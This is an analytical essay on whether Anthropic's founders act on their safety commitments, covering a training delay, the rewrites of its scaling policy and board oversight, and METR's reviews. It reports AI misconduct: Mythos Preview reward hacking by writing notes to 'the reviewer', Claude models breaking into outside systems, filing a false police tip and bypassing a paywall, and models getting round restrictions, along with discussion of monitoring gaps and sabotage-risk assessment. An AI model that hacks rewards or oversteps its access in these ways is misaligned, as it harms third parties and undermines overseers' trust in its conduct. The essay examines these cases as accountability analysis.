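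Anthropic therefore did slightly more than its prospectus had led investors to expect. It delayed one training run, which is far less than slowing the whole company, so it did not contradict itself outright. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei repeated in the same essay that stopping or pausing AI development would be infeasible and undesirable. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

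The six-week delay's effect on the wider danger looks small. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how quickly AI could automate its own development. The group calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5–7% of the six weeks, though it thought this slightly too low. The effect is likely small because research continues during the delay, so Anthropic will start the training run later but with better methods.

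Lifland thought more highly of another step in the same essay. Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The group estimated that keeping this up throughout the period when AI speeds up AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

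These estimates come from people who want a much longer pause, and they measure only time. Better protection against theft could be valuable even if dangerous models arrive on almost the same date. The estimates also aren't direct evidence about motive, because a delay can be expensive for one company while hardly affecting the world.

But investors do not seem to have thought this act would cost them much. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, at $98.85. That rise added about $1.8 billion on paper to the value of each founder's roughly 240 million shares. Share prices move for many reasons, and the founders could not have known how the market would react, but an act that seems to have pleased shareholders is weak evidence that the founders are willing to defy them.

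One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be a natural gap between training runs, while Anthropic used its computers for the later training stages of models it had already started. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose such a deception. Outsiders cannot settle the question from the essay.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment. This makes it less likely that the delay was a sham, because companies racing for the lead do not normally give up that many scarce specialists for show. The evidence would be stronger if these people were still doing safety work well after January, since a company gives up the least by lending out its pretraining staff when it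 has no model to pretrain.

After OpenAI's AI agents broke into other companies' systems during a test in July 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a pause alone does not distinguish Anthropic's founders from the OpenAI leaders they distrusted enough to leave. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of conviction than OpenAI's pause to the extent that nothing had just gone wrong at Anthropic.

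### Six decisions compared

| Decision | What was at stake | Cost to Anthropic | Who decided | Did a written rule require it? | Later reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back the first Claude (2022) | A race to release chatbots | Probably the lead in consumer chatbots, though few foresaw it | The founders | No | Released in March 2023, after ChatGPT |
| Seeking Gulf investment (2025) | Influence for authoritarian governments | None: the founders took the money | Amodei, by memo | No rule forbade it | No; it reversed an earlier refusal of Saudi money |
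| Refusing the Pentagon's terms (2026) | Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | A $200 million contract and exclusion from Pentagon work | Amodei, against some investors' wishes | No: Anthropic could have changed its contract | No |
| Limiting Mythos Preview (2026) | Large-scale hacking | Lost sales, perhaps few because computing power was short | Management, with the trustees' encouragement | No | Wider access from June, then a filtered public version |
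| Not building image and video generators | Computing power for research and safety | Sales, perhaps outweighed by better uses of the chips | Management | No | No |
| Delaying pretraining (2026) | Theft of the model and poor alignment | At least six weeks on the next model | Announced by Amodei | No: Anthropic chose a higher standard | Still in force in early December 2026 |

### How far motive can be inferred from conduct

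The public learns about most of these decisions from Anthropic itself. The number of cautious acts means little without the number of occasions on which the company could have been cautious. If it faced six such decisions and took the careful option in five, it was careful 83% of the time. If it faced fifty and publicised the same five, the figure might be as low as 10%. Readers of its announcements would see the same five acts in both cases. The least flattering of the six decisions came out through a leak, which suggests that the announcements are selective.

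Critics can supply some of the missing cases. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed nine things Anthropic had recently done that seemed to conflict with its talk of caution. Mowshowitz reproduces the list, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Amodei replied with his own list. Besides Mythos and the Pentagon dispute, it includes strict filters against biological weapons, support for California's AI safety law, and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies.

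Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine items better, including the letter to Congress, and described four others as ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown. He thought the good acts that required sacrifice far outweighed the rest. Both men chose their examples to make a point, so neither list is a fair sample. But the exchange put both kinds of example side by side, which Anthropic's announcements and its critics' posts usually don't do.

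Many cautious acts are weak evidence of sincerity if one ordinary motive explains them all. Suppose each act is 1.25 times as likely from sincere founders as from insincere ones, and the chance of sincerity starts at 50%. Five such acts with unrelated causes would raise that chance to about 75%. If all five happened because a reputation for safety sells, they would count as little more than one act, and the chance would be about 56%. In the earlier example, giving up one large contract over safety raised the chance to 83%. The Pentagon refusal therefore deserves more weight than a long list of careful product launches.

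Mowshowitz thinks that in several of the cases on Amodei's list, other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did, in ways the public could not easily see. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he repeated that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it really hurts the company in the short term, and sometimes does not. That seems a fair description of the six decisions too. They make it hard to believe either that the founders care only about money or that they always put safety first.

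The hardest thing to infer is how the founders would act if caution threatened their place in the race. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post offered some illustrative numbers. Imagine that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance if a rival does. If a pause would improve Anthropic's own odds by *d* percentage points but has a probability *r* of handing the lead to a rival, it is worth making, roughly, only when

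*d* > 20*r*.

A short delay with a 5% chance of losing the lead is worthwhile only if it adds more than one point of safety, while a long pause that would certainly lose the lead must add more than 20. Sincere founders who believed these numbers would accept a six-week delay and refuse a two-year pause, which is close to what Amodei says he would do. But the founders supply the numbers, including the judgement that the world is so much better off with them in front. A six-week delay is not evidence of whether they would stop if their own tests showed that a model was too dangerous to build at all.

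All the careful decisions were also voluntary. Willingness helps, since even a strong formal check works better on people who do not resist it. But a record of voluntary acts can't show what would have happened if Amodei had accepted the Pentagon's terms or put Mythos on general sale.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that an earlier, temporary slowdown at Anthropic was a good first step, but that the industry needed pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The same concern applies to the January training run. Amodei has said that Anthropic needs better security and alignment before the run begins, but his announcement gave outsiders no test for whether the company has achieved them. The run can start if the founders decide in January that the work is good enough.

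## How the written safety policy was changed, and who could have stopped it

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause training and releases if its safeguards were not ready for what its models could do. The history of that commitment is the most direct evidence of whether a written promise can bind the founders when nobody outside the company can enforce it.

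### Nine versions in three years

The first version of the policy sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter levels for more capable models. According to GovAI, the policy's central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

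The promise was not absolute. If a model needed safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic committed to act promptly to reduce the risk until they were. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve stopgap measures that gave the same level of assurance, and the company had to withdraw the model only if no stopgap was good enough.

The table below follows the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The table's last column is a rough judgement that the company might not share.

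| Version | In force from | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards are not ready | Sets the original limits |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A general argument for safety replaces fixed tests; full testing at least every six months instead of three | Looser on testing |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for weapons development; no duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
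| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Duty to stop depends on rivals; risk reports and public safety goals added | Much looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; company may pause whenever it sees fit | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
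| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research; fewer staff see unredacted reports; company must disclose redactions | Mixed |

In two of the smaller changes, Anthropic relaxed rules that had become inconvenient. In October 2024, for example, it admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The admission is to the company's credit, because hardly anyone outside would have noticed the delay. But Anthropic responded to the breach partly by extending the deadline to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse tests.

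In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who decides to steal a model, from the threats that its next security standard had to withstand. It had respectable reasons, since few employees could steal a model and the standard was mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from getting weapons advice out of an unguarded one. But the change also made the standard easier to meet eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

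### What replaced the promise to stop

The rewrite of February 24, 2026 divided the policy in two. One part sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. The company no longer promises to stop whenever its own safeguards fall short. It must delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

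In one situation, Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this duty ends if it stops believing that it has a significant lead. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

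| Anthropic's safeguards fall short, and... | Until February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| it is well ahead of every rival | Stop | Delay while the lead lasts |
| every rival with a comparable model is demonstrably careful | Stop | Delay until it matches them |
| a careless rival is close behind | Stop, unless Anthropic first weakened its own rule | No duty to delay |

The last row probably describes the real world best. Suppose Anthropic has four serious rivals and a 70% chance of finding strong evidence that any given one is careful. The duty applies only if Anthropic finds such evidence for all four, so one secretive rival is enough to remove it. If the four cases are independent, the chance of finding evidence for all of them is only 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

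The condition about a lead also limits how much Anthropic can lose. A company three months ahead would have to delay for about three months at most, because by then its lead would be gone. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this duty would seldom require a long delay.

Anthropic is free to do more than the policy requires, and since April 2026 it has said explicitly that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. But this is a statement of intent, and the founders decide when to act on it.

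### Who could have blocked the rewrite

Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The first version also required the board's approval after consultation with the trust. If Kaplan was still the officer in February 2026, both people who proposed the rewrite were founders. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, is married to Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board.

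The trustees had a right to be heard but no veto. In its change log, Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite but does not record how the directors voted or what the trustees thought of it. There is no public sign that the trustees objected. They may have agreed with the changes, or argued against them and lost.

The board had the power to refuse the change. An amendment needs its approval, so if the directors do nothing, the old policy stays in force. This makes the board a stronger check on amendments than on releases, where the directors would have to act to stop something management had already approved.

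In February 2026 the trust had elected at most three of the sitting directors. If all three had opposed the rewrite, and the Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi had supported it, the vote would have been tied 3–3. If the chief executive already had a casting vote, Dario Amodei could then have used it to approve his own proposal. The trustees could have filled their remaining seat before the vote, but only if they had known early enough that the rewrite would be contested.

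Two months later, version 3.2 gave the trustees more power over information. They can now request an outside review of any risk report, and Anthropic must brief them regularly and get their approval for the reviewers it picks. These powers are useful to people who have to judge the founders' work. But the powers are part of the same policy, so the board could remove them after consulting the trust, without its approval.

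Employees could not have stopped the change through the company's complaints process either, because rewriting the policy by the proper procedure does not breach it. An outside firm reviews compliance each year, but it checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were good.

### Why Anthropic says it changed the rule

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, since the danger depends on all AI developers together. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

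The company also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind. That was more honest than breaking the promise when faced with that choice, but it also means nobody will find out whether the founders would have stopped.

Karnofsky's defence relies more on the policy's purpose. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he had always seen the original as a first attempt, and that people should expect a completely new way of managing risk to change dramatically. In earlier writing on "if-then commitments", promises to adopt certain protections if a model reaches certain abilities, he had proposed an escape clause for companies whose rivals ignored such promises. He had hoped voluntary policies would lead to regulation, but political support for slowing AI had since fallen well short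 of what he wanted, so much of the original plan no longer made sense to him.

He also thought the old rule created "wrong incentives", the temptation not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. A simple model shows how this could happen. Let *p* be the probability, in the staff's view, that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Declaring it costs the company *C*, and failing to declare a real crossing does harm *H*. Staff who weigh the two will declare only when

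*p* > *C*/*H*.

With *H* at 10 and *C* at 8, they must be 80% sure before they say anything. If *C* falls to 1, they will speak up when they are 10% sure. A strict rule can have this effect without anyone lying, because people only have to ask for a little more evidence each time.

Something like this may have been happening before the rewrite. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

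Yet in the same episode, Anthropic behaved better than the incentive would suggest. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to set out the risks of the model pursuing harmful aims and how it had reduced them. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, because it did not want to rely on its own close judgment about the threshold. However, Anthropic could manage this extra work in a way that it could not have managed a long halt in training.

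Even if Karnofsky is right about the incentive, a milder rule is better only if it still provides enough protection. For example, if staff declare 20% of real crossings under a strict rule, and each declaration triggers protection worth 10, the average protection per crossing is 2. If they declare 90% under a milder rule, the average rises to 2.7 if the milder response is worth 3, but falls to 0.9 if it is worth 1. An outside assessor who declared 90% of crossings under the strict rule would raise the average to 9.

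### The critics' replies

Chris Painter, policy director at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI models, read a draft of the new policy before its release. He told TIME that the change was understandable but a sign that ways of assessing and reducing the risk were not keeping up with the models. He worried that without clear lines, the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. This criticism is hard to answer because it accepts most of Anthropic's account, and because even a slightly misplaced line forces someone to notice when a model crosses it.

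Several people who argued with Karnofsky on the forum LessWrong thought that Anthropic had never really made a commitment. One wrote that the old policy left out the most important condition, which was whether the company's leaders thought a pause was a good idea. If they didn't, they could change the document. This is the problem of time inconsistency again. The critic thought Anthropic should have called the policy a statement of current intentions.

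Others objected to Karnofsky's claim that big changes were to be expected. They had expected Anthropic to adjust particular safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the idea of stopping if danger passed a certain point, which they considered the reason for having the policy. Karnofsky said he would never have agreed that only the details would change. He accepted that the complaints about broken promises were probably partly true, but was surprised by how few specifics people gave about who had promised what. The published text of the policy supports his critics on that last point.

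A different objection is that AI companies influence how much political support exists. One commenter argued that if Anthropic had to abandon a safety promise because of its competitors, its leaders should have been telling the public loudly that a pause was possible and desirable. Amodei has since called for laws to slow AI development, but not for a pause.

Another commenter was astonished that so few people mentioned money. Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and Karnofsky stood to benefit through his marriage. These financial interests are a good reason to give someone without a stake in the company a vote on weakening its safety rules, though they do not make the two men's arguments wrong.

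After Anthropic rewrote the policy, critics could easily claim that they had predicted the change. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked people to remember that he had been right to call the policy empty, and a reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had said so in advance. Others had said so before the rewrite. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a forum post about the original announcement, complained that Anthropic had presented the policy misleadingly. The commenter pointed out that the policy did not strictly require a pause, and said they did not expect Anthropic to pause until it had sufficient safeguards. That prediction deserves more weight than the complaints that followed the rewrite, because the commenter could rely only on the old text and the company's incentives.

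### A threshold met on expectation

The new policy had its first serious test nine months later, on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the filing. On October 26 the company had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

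There are two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic relied on the second, which requires that the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress and that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

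Doubling the pace means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If capability normally grows by a factor of *g* in a year, at double the pace it grows by *g*². In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. At double the pace, the factor would be 81.

Anthropic based its decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The day before, it had written, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the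 company's July models had crossed the threshold.

Acting on expectations lets Anthropic respond before research speeds up, since a speedup shows up in test scores only after it has happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. As Zinner notes, Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

Meeting the threshold calls for a list of measures that Anthropic had planned in advance:

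- ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers;
- logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, including attempts to fool the company's own auditing methods;
- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
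- published reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent outside expert or organisation.

Some of this work was under way before November. Anthropic had launched the security research projects by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed its goal for internal testing on October 6, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to look for ways past its filters against biological weapons, and compared the results with what outsiders had found between April and September. This supports Karnofsky's view that public goals can get difficult work done without a threat to stop everything, although Anthropic both set the goal and judged that it had met it.

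None of these measures requires Anthropic to slow down. Its duties to delay apply only if it is clearly ahead or all its rivals are demonstrably careful, and it has not said that either is true. It is also unclear whether the November decision gave Anthropic a "highly capable" model, since the company had just said that its newest released model did not meet that standard. Under the policy, questions of interpretation like this go to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

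The old policy, version 2.2, would have been much more demanding. It had a separate threshold for dramatic acceleration, and crossing it required, at a minimum, security strong enough to resist theft by states. If Anthropic could not provide that or an equivalent stopgap, it would have had to stop. The old and new thresholds differ, so the finding of November 2026 might not have met the old one. But a company facing that consequence would have had a strong reason to wait for better evidence before declaring that it had crossed a threshold.

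The early declaration is therefore fairly good evidence for Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Anthropic announced an awkward finding while it was selling shares, though it could have waited for its next risk report. Securities law gave it another reason to disclose the finding, because companies that sell shares can be liable for leaving out important facts. The declaration also fits a less generous reading, that Anthropic was willing to declare the threshold met because doing so no longer had serious consequences for it.

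### Good judgement and a weak rule

The old policy did constrain the founders when following it meant spending money and effort. To comply, Anthropic built filters against weapons advice and tightened its security, and it still counts the pressure to do such work among the policy's successes. There is less reason to think the policy could have made the founders stop a profitable line of models, because they removed that obligation before it could force a long halt, and nobody outside management is known to have tried to prevent the removal.

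At the end of November, Amodei delayed the next training run to improve security and alignment, which is roughly what a strict rule might have required after the announcement about accelerated research. So the founders, using their own judgement, showed some of the caution they had removed from the policy. But Amodei announced a minimum delay of six weeks, whereas under the old rule a halt would have lasted until protections met a set standard.

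The best reading is that the founders replaced a badly designed rule for defensible reasons, and that their ability to do so shows how weak the rule was. They could have fixed the design and kept the promise to stop. Outsiders could have judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, which would have removed the temptation to understate its abilities. Anthropic could also have required the trust's consent for any change that weakened the promise. Trustees might sometimes have defended a bad rule for too long, and people would have argued about which changes counted as weakening. But Anthropic gave the trustees a veto over the choice of outside reviewers that April, so it did not object in principle to giving them a veto.

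Anthropic's newest limit on speed, the 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, is not part of the policy, so management can end it without asking the board. Amodei described the measures he announced in November as first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it left him almost speechless. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly. Waiting 14 days each time would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

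## Whether people who share a view catch their own mistakes

A founder willing to hold back a dangerous model still has to find out that it is dangerous. If the seven founders' errors are strongly correlated, their combined judgment is little better than one person's, and staff who agree with them may overlook the same things. Anthropic has published much about its own mistakes and let outsiders check some of its conclusions, so there is some evidence on how well its people catch errors in practice.

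### What Anthropic noticed by itself

In February 2026 Anthropic's staff saw that Mythos Preview, then in training, had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward for a task without doing it. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

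By that spring Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks for defects and restored them only after fixing them.

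Both repairs took time away from the company's main product, and no outsider had demanded them. This supports the founders' defenders, who would expect people afraid of misaligned models to look hard for early signs of misalignment.

Automated monitors flagged some faulty tasks that human reviewers then dismissed as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Sincere people can easily make this error. For example, if 10% of tasks are faulty, and a monitor flags 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones, only about 31% of its flags are correct, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right most of the time.

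Anthropic had a larger gap in its monitoring of tests. It watched some high-risk tests live, but for the rest it generally ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It paid least attention to tests that outside firms ran.

### The break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, and it found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other people's computer systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the real internet.

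The search missed a batch of transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the batch in August while collecting material to send to METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January. So METR's involvement helped uncover a mistake before METR had read anything, because Anthropic had to assemble a complete set of records for an outside organization.

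Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the four known break-ins and no others as serious.

Ecologists use a method for estimating how many animals they have missed that also works for mistakes. Suppose two groups search separately. One finds *n*₁ mistakes, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are on both lists. If the searches are independent, the second group should find the same share of the first group's mistakes as of all *N* mistakes, so

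*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

If the groups find 20 and 10 mistakes, with 5 in common, the estimated total is 40. They have found 25 between them, which leaves about 15 undiscovered. If there were another 40 mistakes of a kind that neither group would think to look for, their lists would be the same, and the formula would still give 40 when the true number was 80.

One of Anthropic's searches found three break-ins, and the other found the same three plus one more, so the formula gives a total of four, which suggests that none remain. But the numbers are tiny, and the searches were not independent. The same company designed both and relied on AI for much of the reading. A blind spot among its staff would probably have affected both searches.

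### A false tip to the police

Anthropic reported more cases on October 9, 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

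In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Axios reported that Claude, without being asked to, also bypassed a paywall to get vote counts in Georgia during an internal statistics project.

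Outsiders could hardly have caught the false tip, because it probably looked like spam to the police, and Anthropic had the transcript that explained where it came from. The company's own staff may be the only people who can look for mistakes like this one. The two-month delay is therefore a better measure of Anthropic's monitoring than the harmless outcome, since a model could do far more harm in that time than this one did.

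### METR's October review

Anthropic's estimate of the danger from its own models has risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not negligible. In August 2026 the company changed its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", while noting that the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

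METR published its opinion of the new rating on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording after the company's comments but none of its conclusions.

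METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. METR based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

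The reason matters because limited capability is a temporary protection. As a rough illustration, suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned (10% likely) and capable enough (1%), and the safeguards to fail (50%). Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05%. If a later model is 20% likely to be capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises twentyfold to 1%, even though nobody has made a new mistake.

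Seven months earlier, in its March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had questioned the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, meaning its chance of catching a misaligned model. This was METR's main disagreement with the company. Suppose again that a model is 10% likely to be misaligned, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. If it catches 90% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment to about 1%. If it catches only 30%, the chance is still about 7%. Two people who disagree about the assessment's sensitivity can therefore reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same clean result.

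METR's next objection, in May, was that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic revised its text after both reviews.

The October review also gave readers a reason to distrust the public evidence. Anthropic's internal report included examples that the company had withheld from the published version, and those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an independent expert who had read only the published report would have been too confident in that monitoring.

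### How fast the research is moving

METR had much better access for its next piece of work. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. They did not test the unreleased models themselves.

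In November most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores, which had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

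In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall acceleration could plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It judged that the August report had understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

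The difference matters here because the safety policy's threshold for automated research refers to a doubling, though it would be minor in most contexts. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July was low.

This case doesn't fit the theory that people who think alike miss the same things. Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's, and its staff seem to have seen the acceleration before most outsiders did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup. The insiders' judgement was good, but readers had no accurate account of it until an outsider with access to the private report supplied one.

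METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR could share its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not describe, but the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal.

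Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on X. He acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up. This argument is reasonable for a company that thinks AI is moving too fast, but it would also be convenient for one with something embarrassing to hide, and only people who have seen the evidence can tell which kind Anthropic is. Brinsa identifies McCandlish as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, which means that both people who approve a risk report are founders.

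Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. The founders' supporters argue that conviction can be seen in budgets, and this check would have tested that claim more directly than anything Anthropic has published.

### Staff who object

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, announced his resignation in a public letter on February 9, 2026. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself and at Anthropic, where people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

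The letter is hard to use as evidence because Sharma did not name any decision he thought wrong or any rule that had been broken. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop if its safeguards fell short fifteen days later, but he did not mention that policy, so the letter does not link the two events. He also wrote warmly about much of his work there. However, he was well placed to see how the company behaved under pressure, and his description matches the gradual bending of judgement that critics worry about. One resignation among thousands of employees cannot show how common his experience was.

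Anthropic's formal channel covers only breaches of the safety policy, so a complaint as general as his would not fit it. One of the routes for reporting a breach also goes directly to a founder, because McCandlish is the officer.

California's SB 53, an AI safety law that took effect in January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks if they tell the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public. The protection applies even when the company has followed its own rules. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous complaints, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and pass complaints to their officers and directors at least quarterly.

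These protections make it safer to report a danger, but employees have to notice it first. If a company hires people who agree with its founders, few of them may think a decision needs reporting. Those who disagree may prefer to leave, as Sharma did, and a company that loses them becomes gradually worse at finding its own mistakes.

### Scrutiny by invitation

Much of this criticism is possible only because Anthropic asked for it or published the facts. The August risk report disclosed several embarrassing lapses, including a case in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with disclosing things it did not have to and praises it for letting METR study its research so closely, though he would have liked fewer redactions.

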